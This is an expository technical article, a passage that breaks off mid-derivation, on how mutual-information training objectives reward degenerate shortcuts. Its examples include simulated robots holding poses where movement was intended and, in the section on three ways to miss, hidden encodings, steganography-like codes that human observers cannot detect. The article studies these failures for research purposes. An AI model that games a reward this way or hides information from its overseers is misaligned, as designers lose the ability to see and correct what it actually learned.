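# Degenerate Shortcuts When Models Are Trained to Maximize Mutual Information

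## Mutual information and how it becomes a training signal

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Machine learning researchers have turned it into a training objective. Usually, a model receives a variable, often a number drawn at random, and produces an output. A second model then predicts the variable from the output, and the first model earns a reward when the prediction is correct. Researchers have used variants of this scheme to teach simulated robots separate behaviours and to give image generators adjustable settings. A recent variant, *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026), rewards a language model for answers that reveal which of N numbered strategies the prompt asked for.

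This objective is attractive because nobody has to describe a task. A designer who wants a robot to have fifty different behaviours can draw a number from 1 to 50, show it to the robot, and reward any behaviour that reveals the number. But the reward depends only on how well the second model can tell the fifty cases apart, so a robot that stands still in fifty slightly different poses can collect nearly all of it. A solution like this, which scores near the maximum of the objective without the property the designer wanted, is a degenerate shortcut. Such shortcuts exist largely because of how mutual information is defined.

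### Entropy and information

The entropy of a variable Z is its average uncertainty:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and each contributes its surprise, −log p(z), weighted by its probability. Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.081 bits, the weighted average of 0.0145 bits of surprise for heads and 6.64 for tails. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain.

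Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from seeing a second variable S:

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

Here H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once S is known. If the two variables are independent, knowing S does not reduce the uncertainty about Z, and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning that knowing S reduces uncertainty about Z by the same amount as knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S.

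*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives the example of a line that carries the symbols 0 and 1 equally often, with noise that flips one symbol in a hundred. More than 1% of the information is lost, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. After receiving a 0, the receiver is left with 0.081 bits of doubt, as with the 99-to-1 coin above, so each symbol delivers 0.919 bits. If the noise grows until the received symbols have no connection with the ones sent, half of them are still right by luck, but the line delivers zero information, because the receiver could do equally well by flipping a coin.

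Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telephone company can ignore meaning because its callers supply it, and the engineers only have to design the code. When mutual information becomes a training objective, optimisation determines the code, and there are no callers to supply the meaning.

### A bound that a learned decoder can supply

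The random number or vector that the model receives is called a latent code, z (or a "skill" in robotics), and the output is s. Rewarding the model with I(Z;S) directly would require p(z|s), the true probability of each code given the output. Nobody can write that down when s is the state of a walking robot or a page of text. *The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov, 2003) replaced p(z|s) with a learned decoder, which other papers call a discriminator, a classifier, a reconstructor or a listener.

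First, write out the definition. The remaining uncertainty H(Z|S) is the average of −log p(z|s), so, with E for the average over codes and outputs,

I(Z;S) = H(Z) + E[log p(z|s)]

Next, take any decoder q(z|s) at all, good or bad, and split the second term in two:

E[log p(z|s)] = E[log q(z|s)] + E[log (p(z|s) / q(z|s))]

The last piece is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, averaged over outputs. It is never negative. For any positive number x, log x is at most x − 1 (in nats), so the average of log(q/p) under p is at most the average of q/p − 1, which is the total of q minus the total of p, and both totals are 1. That makes the average of log(q/p) zero or less, and the average of log(p/q) zero or more. Dropping a term that is never negative can only lower the right-hand side, which leaves

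I(Z;S) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)]

This is the variational lower bound. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that it falls short of the mutual information by exactly the term Barber and Agakov dropped, so the bound is tight when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones. On Shannon's noisy line, a decoder that is only 90% sure of each symbol when it should be 99% sure gives a bound of 0.816 bits instead of 0.919. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which studies models that score other models' answers, gives the same proof in almost the same steps.

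In training, the bound turns into a reward for each attempt. The program draws a code z, the model produces s, and the decoder assigns a probability to every possible code. The model then receives log q(z|s) − log p(z), evaluated at the code it actually had. With eight equally likely codes, a clueless decoder assigns 1/8 to each and the reward is zero. A decoder that is certain and right yields 3 bits, and one that leans towards the wrong code can push the reward below zero. (All of these averages come from samples, and samples limit how much information anyone can certify, a problem that matters most for contrastive image learning.)

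The model's output may also pass through an environment before it reaches the decoder. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applies the bound to an agent's actions and the states that follow them. The environment acts as the encoder by turning an action into a state, and the decoder tries to infer the action from that state. The bound needs only samples from the environment, not a formula for it, which is a large part of why the method suits robots.

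The model, which acts as the sender, and the decoder learn together. Barber and Agakov's algorithm alternates between adjusting the sender to suit the current decoder and adjusting the decoder to suit the current sender. Both steps increase the same objective. Poole and colleagues contrast this with generative adversarial networks, in which two networks have opposing objectives. Because the sender and decoder share an objective, they can settle on any code that works. For example, there are 40,320 ways to match a robot's eight skills one-to-one with eight clearly distinguishable behaviors, all worth 3 bits, and the same is true for any other eight such behaviors.

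A small experiment by Barber and Agakov produced such a convention. They passed thirty images of handwritten 1s and 8s through seven noisy on–off units and used a simple decoder to reconstruct the images from fifty samples of the units. Two of the images produced nearly the same pattern, except that unit five fired at a different rate, and the decoder drew one of them with a visibly larger bottom loop, as in the original. No one had assigned loop size to unit five. The convention happened to match something a person can see, but the objective didn't require that.

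### Reconstruction error in disguise

Plenty of systems never ask a decoder to pick a code from a list. They ask a network to rebuild the source, perhaps an image, and train it to make the squared error small. This is the same bound with a particular decoder. Suppose that q(z|s) is a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on the network's guess μ(s) with a fixed variance σ². The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus the squared distance from the centre:

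log q(z|s) = constant − ‖z − μ(s)‖² / 2σ²

Averaging this and adding H(Z), which training cannot change because the source is fixed, gives a bound equal to a constant minus a multiple of the mean squared error. Reducing the error therefore raises the bound. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, make this argument for autoencoders, networks that turn an input into an internal representation and then rebuild the input from it. They conclude that training an autoencoder to reduce reconstruction error maximizes a lower bound on the information that the representation carries about the input.

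If the decoder's variance can also adjust, the best bound for a single source number drawn from the standard normal distribution is −½ log₂ D bits, where D is the mean squared error. Each fourfold cut in the error raises the bound by one bit.

Vincent and colleagues titled their next subsection "Merely Retaining Information is Not Enough". An encoder that copies its input unchanged keeps all the information but learns nothing. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck, a representation with fewer dimensions than the input. This forces the network to discard some information but doesn't determine how it encodes the rest.

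### Why size does not count

Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of either variable. For discrete variables, if s′ = f(s) and f is invertible, then s and s′ determine each other, so seeing either one leaves the same uncertainty about z. The mutual information is H(Z) minus that uncertainty, so it is the same too.

Continuous variables need one more step, because their entropy does depend on the units. Write the information as an average of a log ratio:

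I(Z;S) = E[log (p(z,s) / (p(z) p(s)))]

Changing coordinates from s to s′ multiplies the density p(s) by the Jacobian, a factor that measures how much the map expands or squeezes space near each point. It multiplies the joint density p(z,s) by the same factor, which therefore cancels in the ratio p(z,s)/(p(z)p(s)) and leaves the mutual information unchanged. *Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, gives this proof in a few lines, and *Beyond Normal* (2023) gives a formal one for all continuous one-to-one maps. For example, recording a position in kilometres instead of metres lowers both the entropy of s and the entropy of s given z by about 10 bits, so the difference between them, which is the mutual information, stays the same.

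What this does to a reward shows up in the simplest case with noise. Let z come from the standard normal distribution, and let the output be

s = az + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation b. The number a sets how far the output moves in response to the code. Shannon proved that when independent noise adds to a signal, the information is the entropy of the sum minus the entropy of the noise. A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πev), and the variance of s is a² + b². Subtracting gives

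I(Z;S) = ½ log₂(2πe(a² + b²)) − ½ log₂(2πeb²) = ½ log₂(1 + a²/b²)

The mutual information depends only on the ratio a/b. A robot that shifts one joint by about 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) with noise of 0.001 radians has a ratio of 10, and so does a robot that walks about 10 metres with noise of 1 metre. Both convey ½ log₂ 101 = 3.33 bits, roughly enough to tell ten cases apart. If the first robot steadies its joint until the noise is 0.0001 radians, it conveys 6.64 bits. The walking robot gains only about one bit by doubling its distance at the same noise.

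When the noise is fixed, distance does help in the formula. But travel also adds noise, since small errors add up over many steps, while a pose is easy to repeat exactly. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* about simulated robots, some of which learned postures instead of movement. They point out that the objective has infinitely many optima because of the invariance, and that training tends to find whichever is easiest to reach.

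Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the codes, because the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. For N equally likely codes, this limit is log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two codes, 3 for eight and 5.64 for fifty. Near the limit, there is little incentive to do more. With two codes and a decoder that is right 99 times in 100, the robot already has 0.919 of the possible 1 bit, so anything else it does, including crossing the room, can add at most 0.081 bits.

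Invertible transformations leave the true mutual information unchanged, but they can change the estimated bound, because a real decoder reads some encodings more easily than others. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, separated the two effects. They split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and passed each half through a network that was invertible by construction, so the true information between the halves could not change. Training on an estimated bound still made the top half's representation better for recognising digits with a linear classifier. They then trained the same kind of invertible network to make the classifier's job as hard as possible, and accuracy fell well below the roughly 85% that raw pixels give, although the information was again preserved. They argue from this that such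 methods owe much of their success to the choice of networks and estimators, and only loosely to mutual information. The results also mean that an output can contain more information than a particular decoder can extract, and this gap becomes wide when agents develop private codes.

### Three ways to miss

One way training on this objective can fail is collapse, where the output carries no information about the code z. Training can get stuck there because, if outputs do not depend on z, the best a decoder can do is repeat the prior probabilities, q(z|s) = p(z). The reward log q(z|s) − log p(z) is then zero for every output, so it does not push the model toward any of them. Other terms in the objective can also hold the model there, such as a KL penalty, which penalizes moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model. Collapse is at least visible in the score, which stays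 near zero. Shah and colleagues depict their language model's starting condition this way, with answers that are independent of the strategy number. They also mention "posterior collapse" in variational autoencoders, where a powerful generating network learns to ignore its latent code.

A trivial encoding scores well on a mutual information objective. Its outputs are visibly different, but the differences are useless, as with the robot and its fifty poses. A researcher will notice the problem after watching a few videos, but not from the training curve alone.

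In a hidden encoding, the decoder uses information that a human observer does not notice or understand. This resembles steganography, which hides information in an innocent-looking message so that only some readers can recover it, but here the hiding may arise from training without any intent. Inspecting the outputs helps little because they may look exactly as the designer hoped. The invariance proof also covers this case. A cipher with a fixed key is an invertible map, so an encrypted output carries exactly as many bits about z as the plain one, and the reward is just as high once the decoder has learned the key.

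## Simulated robots that learn postures instead of movement

Some methods meant to teach simulated robots to run, jump and turn instead teach them to stand still in slightly different poses. Engineers usually train such robots by reinforcement learning. A program called a policy picks each movement, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. But it is hard to write a reward function that produces a backflip. Unsupervised skill discovery postpones that work. The robot first practises without a task and builds up a set of numbered behaviours, called skills. When it is later given a task, a second policy (a meta-controller) only has to choose which skill to run next.

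### The DIAYN algorithm

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, DIAYN. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program draws a skill number z, with every number equally likely, and keeps it for a whole episode (one attempt of up to 1,000 time steps).
2. The policy receives z along with the robot's current state s, which includes its joint angles and velocities, and picks an action.
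3. A discriminator, which is this method's decoder, reads the resulting state and assigns a probability to every skill.
4. The policy earns log q(z|s) − log p(z) for that step, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more.
5. The discriminator trains on the same states to predict z better.

The agent receives the variational lower bound as its reward at every step. With N equally likely skills, the −log p(z) term is the constant log N. It keeps the reward above zero whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so longer episodes give more total reward. Without the constant, the reward would be negative at every step, and the best policy would end the episode as soon as possible, by falling over if falling ends the episode.

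The full objective has two more terms, which involve the action A:

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

The term H(A|S) rewards varied actions across all the skills together. The last term penalizes actions that reveal the skill when the state does not, because an outside observer cannot see an action that leaves no trace. (Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm gripping a cup that doesn't move, where nobody can tell how hard it grips.) Since I(A;Z|S) equals H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z), the two H(A|S) terms cancel and leave

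H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

Each skill should be easy to recognise from the state while acting as randomly as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the randomness term a weight of 0.1.

*Diversity Is All You Need* adds a term that rewards skills for acting randomly, which was expected to produce useful behaviour. The paper acknowledges that "a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable" without making them different in any way that matters. But a skill that acts randomly also wanders, and the discriminator confuses skills that wander near each other. To stay recognisable, they would have to move well apart and so explore more of the world. This argument is reasonable for a dot drifting around a box, but weaker for a robot that can hold a pose while its motors jitter, because two poses only have to differ by more than the jitter.

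DIAYN builds on VIC, a method introduced in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016). VIC's decoder infers the skill from the first and last states of an episode, so its skills differ in where they end up, whatever path they take. VIC also learns how often to draw each skill. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried this, the skills that were already distinctive were drawn more often and got most of the practice, and the effective number of skills fell about tenfold. DIAYN therefore draws every skill with equal probability.

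Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, turned the decoder around. Their method, DADS, uses the symmetry of mutual information and trains a network to predict the next state s′ from the current state and the skill. The reward is

log [q(s′|s,z) / Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ)] + log L

where the sum runs over L skills drawn at random. It is high when the robot's own skill predicts the move well and the other skills predict it badly. This favours predictable behaviour. A simulated cheetah that flips lands unpredictably, for example, so flipping earns less.

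### What the robots learned

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on three standard simulated bodies: the half-cheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane), the one-legged hopper and the four-legged ant. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, but never in a straight line.

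Some of these skills scored well on tasks the robot had never practised. A few hopper skills hopped or stood for a whole episode and scored at least 1,000 points on the usual hopping reward, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for policies trained directly on it. The ant's standard reward includes a survival bonus, so a robot that does nothing scores nearly 1,000, and none of the ant's learned skills beat that. With a meta-controller on top of the skills, the half-cheetah cleared a row of hurdles and the ant visited five waypoints in order. Both did better than three established methods that learned the tasks without skills.

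Park and colleagues got very different results with the ant. They gave it a continuous two-dimensional skill and let the discriminator see the full state. Under DIAYN, the ant learned to take various postures in place. DADS also produced postures, and the ant did not learn to walk under either method even when the skill had five dimensions.

Park and colleagues then measured how much the robot's state changed between the start and end of an episode, after rescaling every dimension of the state by its typical spread under random behaviour. On the half-cheetah and the ant, policies trained with DIAYN and DADS for 2 million episodes changed the state less on average than a policy that acted at random. The researchers think this is natural, because z is easier to recover accurately when the robot is still and predictable.

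Park and colleagues also measured the skills on a hurdle task. They trained eight half-cheetah skills, then a meta-controller that earned one point per hurdle cleared. DIAYN and DADS skills did worse after 2 million episodes of training than after 500,000. Park and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which they say draws the half-cheetah away from running and jumping and towards posing.

The half-cheetah of Eysenbach and colleagues cleared its hurdles, so DIAYN does not always end in postures. The two studies used different hurdles and settings, and nobody has isolated which difference matters. If Park and colleagues are right that DIAYN drifts towards posing as training continues, the length of training may be part of the explanation, and some early successes may be partly due to stopping before that happened.

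### Why a posture is enough

Since mutual information ignores the size of a movement, postures can score as well as walking. The discriminator can predict z from the angles of the ant's joints, and Park and colleagues call such slight changes of state a "lower-hanging fruit" than large ones. *Learning Skills Diverse in Value-Relevant Features* (Smith, Luketina and colleagues, 2022) explains why. An action moves a joint directly, but the robot's location changes only after a long run of coordinated actions. When an untrained ant happens to twitch a knee, the discriminator can already use the new angle to predict z, so the twitch is rewarded, while walking brings no extra reward until the ant can more or less walk.

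Smith and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how strongly each input affects a network's output, to check which parts of the ant's state the DIAYN discriminator relied on. The discriminator distinguished skills mainly by easily controlled features such as joint angles. The researchers also warn that agents may learn to manipulate the state in ways people cannot perceive. The difference between trivial and hidden encodings is therefore a matter of degree here, because a discriminator that receives joint angles as exact numbers can separate poses that would look identical on video.

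### Why exploring lowers the reward

Walking is also at a disadvantage because it takes the agent to new states. When the agent reaches a new state, the discriminator has not yet learned which skill leads there, so it probably guesses wrong, the reward is low, and the agent learns to stay away. Gregor and colleagues noticed this problem in 2016, and Strouse, Baumli and colleagues call it "pessimistic exploration" in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021).

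The sums are lopsided. With 16 equally likely skills, the reward is log q(z|s) + log 16, and it cannot exceed log 16, which is 2.77 nats:

| Probability the discriminator gives the right skill | Reward per step (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (confidently wrong) | −1.83 |
| 1/16 (no idea) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.67 |
| 0.99 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 2.77 |

If a simulated ant has 16 postures and the discriminator recognises each with probability 0.99, the ant collects about 552 nats of reward over a 200-step episode. Perfect recognition would add only 2 more. If one skill instead walks away for the second half of the episode, into states where the discriminator assigns equal probability to all 16 skills, the reward for those 100 steps drops from 276 nats to zero. Even if the ant kept walking in later episodes until the discriminator had learned the new states perfectly, it would gain only 1 nat per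 episode over holding the posture. A discriminator that generalised well to new states would reduce the initial loss but would not increase this gain.

Strouse and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Four Rooms, a grid of 104 squares. The agent starts in one corner, has 20 steps per episode and can reach all but one of the squares, so it could learn up to 103 skills that each end in a different square. They gave it 128 skill numbers and a discriminator whose only input was the final square. The agent never learned more than 30 distinguishable skills and barely left the first room.

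Their remedy, DISDAIN, starts from the observation that a discriminator can be unsure for two quite different reasons. Sometimes several skills really do lead to the same state, and then the policy needs to change. At other times the discriminator has simply seen too little data, and then the policy should go back for more. To tell these apart, they trained several discriminators and added a bonus for disagreement:

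H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

In familiar states, the discriminators give similar predictions, even when those predictions are all uncertain, and the bonus is close to zero. In new states, their predictions differ and the bonus is positive. With the bonus, the agent explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, around 90 in the best runs. The bonus also increased the number of skills across 57 Atari games.

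*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) describes a drawback. The bonus for a state shrinks as any skill visits it, so the first skills to reach the state use up the bonus and the rest get no bonus for reaching it.

DISDAIN also solves only half of the problem. In Four Rooms, the agent's state is just its location. The first room has roughly 25 squares, so an agent with 128 skills soon runs out of distinguishable places there and can increase its reward only by leaving. An ant with 16 skills has enough distinguishable postures without walking. An exploration bonus would remove the penalty for walking, but once the bonus had faded, the ant would still have no particular reason to walk.

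### Showing the discriminator only position

A much cruder fix worked best in practice. Eysenbach and colleagues pointed out that the discriminator can receive some function f(s) instead of the whole state s, and for the ant they suggested its centre of mass. Sharma and colleagues named this the x-y prior. A discriminator that receives only position makes the same prediction for every posture at a given spot, so the ant gets no reward for posing and has to travel instead.

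Smith and colleagues measured how much the x-y prior helps. They trained 16 ant skills, picked random goals within a 4-by-4-metre square around the starting point, ran every skill and kept the best one for each goal. A skill scored 1 if it came within a metre of the goal. DIAYN averaged 0.360 with the full state and 0.972 with the x-y prior. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, given as much practice on each goal as it took to try all the skills, scored 0.174.

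But the x-y prior only changes what the discriminator can see, and the objective still does not reward distance. The ant only needs to reach places far enough apart for the discriminator to distinguish them. In Park and colleagues' plots, ants trained with the prior still travelled less far than ants trained with the team's own method, which rewards distance directly. The prior also does not make a skill precise. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that on a simple grid, without the randomness term, two skills reach the optimum by splitting the squares evenly and each roaming over its own half. Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in the ant. Even with the x-y prior, a single DIAYN skill took widely different paths from one run to the next, and a meta-controller could not combine such skills to reach a goal. It could combine DADS skills, which have to be predictable.

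The larger problem is that someone had to know that position mattered. Choosing f(s) is easier than writing a reward function, but it is the same kind of work, which unsupervised skill discovery was meant to postpone. The choice also limits which skills are learned. Park and colleagues note that an ant trained with the x-y prior neglects skills other than locomotion, such as turning on the spot.

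For some tasks, nobody can write down f(s). Smith and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that sees through a camera. No one can pick out a coordinate for a dish's spiciness from the pixels, and a robot rewarded for producing distinguishable images might knock every jar off the shelf without adding any spice. They built a small version with a simulated arm that learned from images and whose movements shifted a colour standing in for flavour. DIAYN's skills covered less of the colour range than a random agent did, presumably because the arm's own position and speed were easier to control.

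Their alternative learns the features. A network first learns to predict future reward on a few example tasks. A narrow layer compresses what the network has learned, and the discriminator receives only that layer's output. On the ant's goals, this scored 0.954, almost as high as the x-y prior, without anyone specifying x and y. But someone still had to choose the example tasks, and all three involved reaching a place. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) uses several discriminators, each of which receives a different part of the robot's observations and gives its own reward, but the designer still has to divide the observations.

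### Whether the objective is to blame

*Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (Laskin, 2022) shows that DIAYN also learns a small set of static skills on several bodies other than the ant in DeepMind Control, another collection of simulated environments. Laskin also ran a comparison that casts some doubt on DIAYN's early success with the hopper. OpenAI Gym, the collection that Eysenbach and colleagues used, ends the episode when the hopper loses its balance, while DeepMind Control lets the episode continue.

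Laskin tested three agents on both versions: DIAYN, a curiosity-driven agent, and one that earned a point for every time step. Laskin measured the hopping reward but didn't give it to any of them during training. In Gym, DIAYN and the point-per-step agent both scored higher on hopping than the curiosity-driven agent. In DeepMind Control, both their scores collapsed. Laskin attributes this to Gym's early ending, which confines the hopper to the few things it can do without falling over. The constant log N in DIAYN's reward probably helps too, because it adds reward for every extra step, so a hopper that stays upright earns more whatever its skills do.

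Laskin nevertheless defends the objective and blames the discriminators, which need far too many examples to cope with a large range of behaviours. As evidence, the post presents Contrastive Intrinsic Control, a new method with a stronger discriminator that beat earlier mutual information methods by a factor of 1.78 on a set of benchmark tasks. But this method rewards the agent according to an estimate of how varied its state changes are, and the discriminator only helps to learn the representation used for that estimate. The reward gives the agent a reason to move that a DIAYN agent lacks, so the result doesn't rule out a fault in objectives that reward distinguishability alone.

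Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a more convincing account in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*. In their view, maximizing mutual information mostly matches behaviours to skill numbers and does little to create the behaviours. Those come from random exploration in DIAYN, and from recordings of human motion in methods that imitate people. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) also brings in outside preferences, using a model that handles both images and text to re-weight the skill reward.

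Rho and colleagues had robots learn skills by playing competitive games. Two copies of a robot compete at sumo, fencing, air hockey or boxing, and each receives the game's reward plus a mutual information reward for making its five or six skills distinguishable. To compare methods, they had a language model describe videos of each skill and measured how much the descriptions differed in meaning. On the ant and a humanoid robot, their skills scored about twice as high as those from the best of three other methods, which included DIAYN and DADS. On a robot arm, they scored 28% higher. The other methods had no game to learn from, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of having a source of useful behaviour. Rho and colleagues also had to limit the discriminator's input to the robot's own body, because otherwise it could have told the skills apart by the opponent's behaviour.

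## Rewarding distance as well as distinguishability

The main fix for posing robots is to make the reward depend on the size of a movement. Park and colleagues proposed this as Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD) in the same 2022 paper that documented the posing ants. LSD starts from the mutual information bound, removes one term and adds one constraint. Later methods mostly keep this structure and change how they measure distance.

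### From the bound to the LSD reward

Suppose that a skill z is a pair of numbers from the standard normal distribution, and that the decoder reads the first state s₀ and the last state sₙ of an episode, as in VIC. A network φ turns each state into a pair of numbers too. Write Δ for the change φ(sₙ) − φ(s₀), and let the decoder be a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on Δ. Then

log q(z|s₀,sₙ) = constant − ½‖z − Δ‖² = constant + Δᵀz − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖²

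Training cannot change the average of ‖z‖², which depends only on how the program draws skills, so two terms remain. The alignment term Δᵀz grows when Δ is long and points the same way as z. The norm term −½‖Δ‖² penalizes length. Their sum peaks when Δ equals z, so the robot gains nothing by going further. The network φ can also produce the required length by scaling up a small movement. If a knee turns by 0.01 radians, a φ that multiplies the angle by 100 gives a Δ of length 1.

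LSD keeps the alignment term and drops the norm term. Without a further condition this would make things worse, because training could raise the reward without limit by scaling up φ. Park and colleagues therefore require φ to be 1-Lipschitz, which means that it never places two states further apart than they really are:

maximize E[(φ(sₙ) − φ(s₀))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

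For a skill vector of length 1, the reward now cannot exceed ‖sₙ − s₀‖, the distance between the first and last states. A robot that shifts a joint by 0.01 radians earns at most 0.01, while one that walks 10 metres can earn 10, even though mutual information could be the same for both.

The total change in φ is the sum of the changes at each step, so the robot can receive its reward step by step:

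r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

Here s′ is the state that follows s. An ant trained with DIAYN receives reward for every step it holds a recognisable pose. With LSD, the ant receives reward for getting into the pose but none for staying there, and the rewards from swinging a leg back and forth cancel out.

The skills still have to differ, because z averages to zero and a robot that does the same thing for every z therefore earns zero on average. For two numbered skills, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) would let a robot make the same long run for both and still earn a positive average reward. LSD uses (1, −1) and (−1, 1) instead, so the robot would lose under one skill what it earned under the other.

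### What LSD changed

When trained with LSD on continuous skills, the ant walked far from its starting point in almost every direction. With 16 discrete skills, it learned five ways of walking, six rotations, three poses and two flips. On the half-cheetah's hurdle task, LSD got better with more training, while DIAYN and DADS got worse.

Park and colleagues then tested which parts of the reward mattered by varying how it compares z with φ, whether it uses the change in φ or just its value, and whether the Lipschitz constraint applies. The ant covered far less area whenever any of the three parts of LSD was missing. Adding the constraint to DIAYN did not produce large movements. The constraint stops φ from exaggerating a small change, but DIAYN's squared error still only rewards bringing φ(s) close to z. Skill vectors from a two-dimensional normal distribution are about 1.25 long on average,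 and an ant can probably cover that distance by bending several joints.

A toy experiment without any joints shows another difference. The agent is a point on a plane that can move up to one unit along each axis per step. It trains in ten-step episodes, then has 100 steps to reach a random goal without further training. LSD picks the skill that points from φ(current state) towards φ(goal) and updates this choice as the agent moves. DIAYN picks the skill that its decoder predicts will lead to the goal. The table gives the share of goals reached.

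| Largest goal coordinate | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN with position hidden from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

DIAYN's skills correspond to places that the agent visited in training, while LSD's correspond to directions, which the agent can keep following to places it hasn't visited. However, LSD loses some variety. In continuous LSD, the length of z has no effect on the skill, and the ant learns little besides walking as far as possible.

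### Distance depends on the units

Unlike mutual information, Euclidean distance changes with the units, so anyone who rewards it has to decide how much a radian of knee rotation counts relative to a metre of travel. Park and colleagues divided each dimension of the state by its spread over 10,000 episodes of random behaviour. They acknowledge that LSD's skills still depend on the shape of the region that the robot can reach in these rescaled units. This works well for the ant because its location, unlike its joint angles, does not have a limited range.

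Rewarding distance works less well for a robot arm at a table, because the gripper and the object have positions in the same space. Moving the empty gripper by 20 centimetres counts as much as moving the object by 20 centimetres, and is much easier. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that LSD, when given the full state, moved the arm in every direction and ignored the object, and that DIAYN did the same. LSD had moved objects successfully in the 2022 paper, but in those tests it received only the object's part of the state, which is the same sort of help as the x-y prior.

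Their own method, CSD, measures how unusual a change is for the robot's current skills. A network predicts the next state as a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), and the distance is

d(s,s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

In one dimension, this is the squared number of standard deviations between the actual outcome and the network's prediction. Suppose the gripper's position typically varies by 1 centimetre per step and the object's by 0.01 centimetres, because the robot seldom touches it. A 1-centimetre movement of the gripper then has a distance of 1, and a 0.1-centimetre movement of the object has a distance of 100. As the robot gets better at pushing the object, the predicted spread grows and the distance for a given push shrinks, so things the robot cannot yet do earn relatively more reward.

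Park, Lee and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. None of the methods were rewarded for completing the tasks. A task counted as learned if at least one of 50 runs completed it. With 16 numbered skills, CSD learned 10 of the 13 on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS. CSD assigned a large distance to the sliding cabinet early in training and a smaller one once the robot could move the door, and the kettle and microwave followed.

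CSD needs no list of important coordinates, but it assumes that changes that are hard to achieve are worthwhile. A robot that threw the kettle across the room would produce an unusual transition, and could receive more reward than one that lifted it gently. The researchers mention that the method may miss slow movements because it favours large changes.

### Time steps as the distance

Neither of these distances suits a robot that sees through a camera. A change in lighting can alter most of an image's pixels, so Euclidean distance between images means little, and the CSD paper did not test its distance on pixels. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead used the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to another, which stays the same however the robot observes the world.

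They also gave the whole family of methods a common definition. Mutual information is the KL divergence between two distributions: p(s,z), which describes states and skills as they actually occur together, and p(s)p(z), which describes them as if they were independent. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance W:

I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

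The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose one of two equally likely skills ends at position +a and the other at −a. The mutual information between skill and position is 1 bit for any a above zero. If skill and position were independent, half of the probability would be on the wrong pairings, such as the first skill at −a. If probability can move only between positions and not between skills, that half must move 2a, so the Wasserstein dependency, which is the distance between the actual and independent distributions, is a. Two poses 0.01 units either side of the start score 0.01, and two walks of 10 units in opposite directions score 10.

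Nobody can compute this directly for a robot, but a standard theorem (Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality) turns it into a search over functions:

I_W(S;Z) = the maximum over 1-Lipschitz f of E[f(s,z)] − E[f(s,z̃)]

In the second average, z̃ is a skill drawn independently of the state. Park, Rybkin and Levine restrict f to the form φ(s)ᵀz, which makes the second average zero because z̃ averages to zero. Applying the first average to the last state and subtracting φ(s₀) gives the LSD objective again. The subtraction doesn't change the average, because φ(s₀) is independent of z. LSD therefore approximately maximizes the Wasserstein dependency measure for Euclidean distance.

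With time as the distance, the constraint becomes very simple. Two consecutive states are at most one step apart, so φ may change by at most 1 per step:

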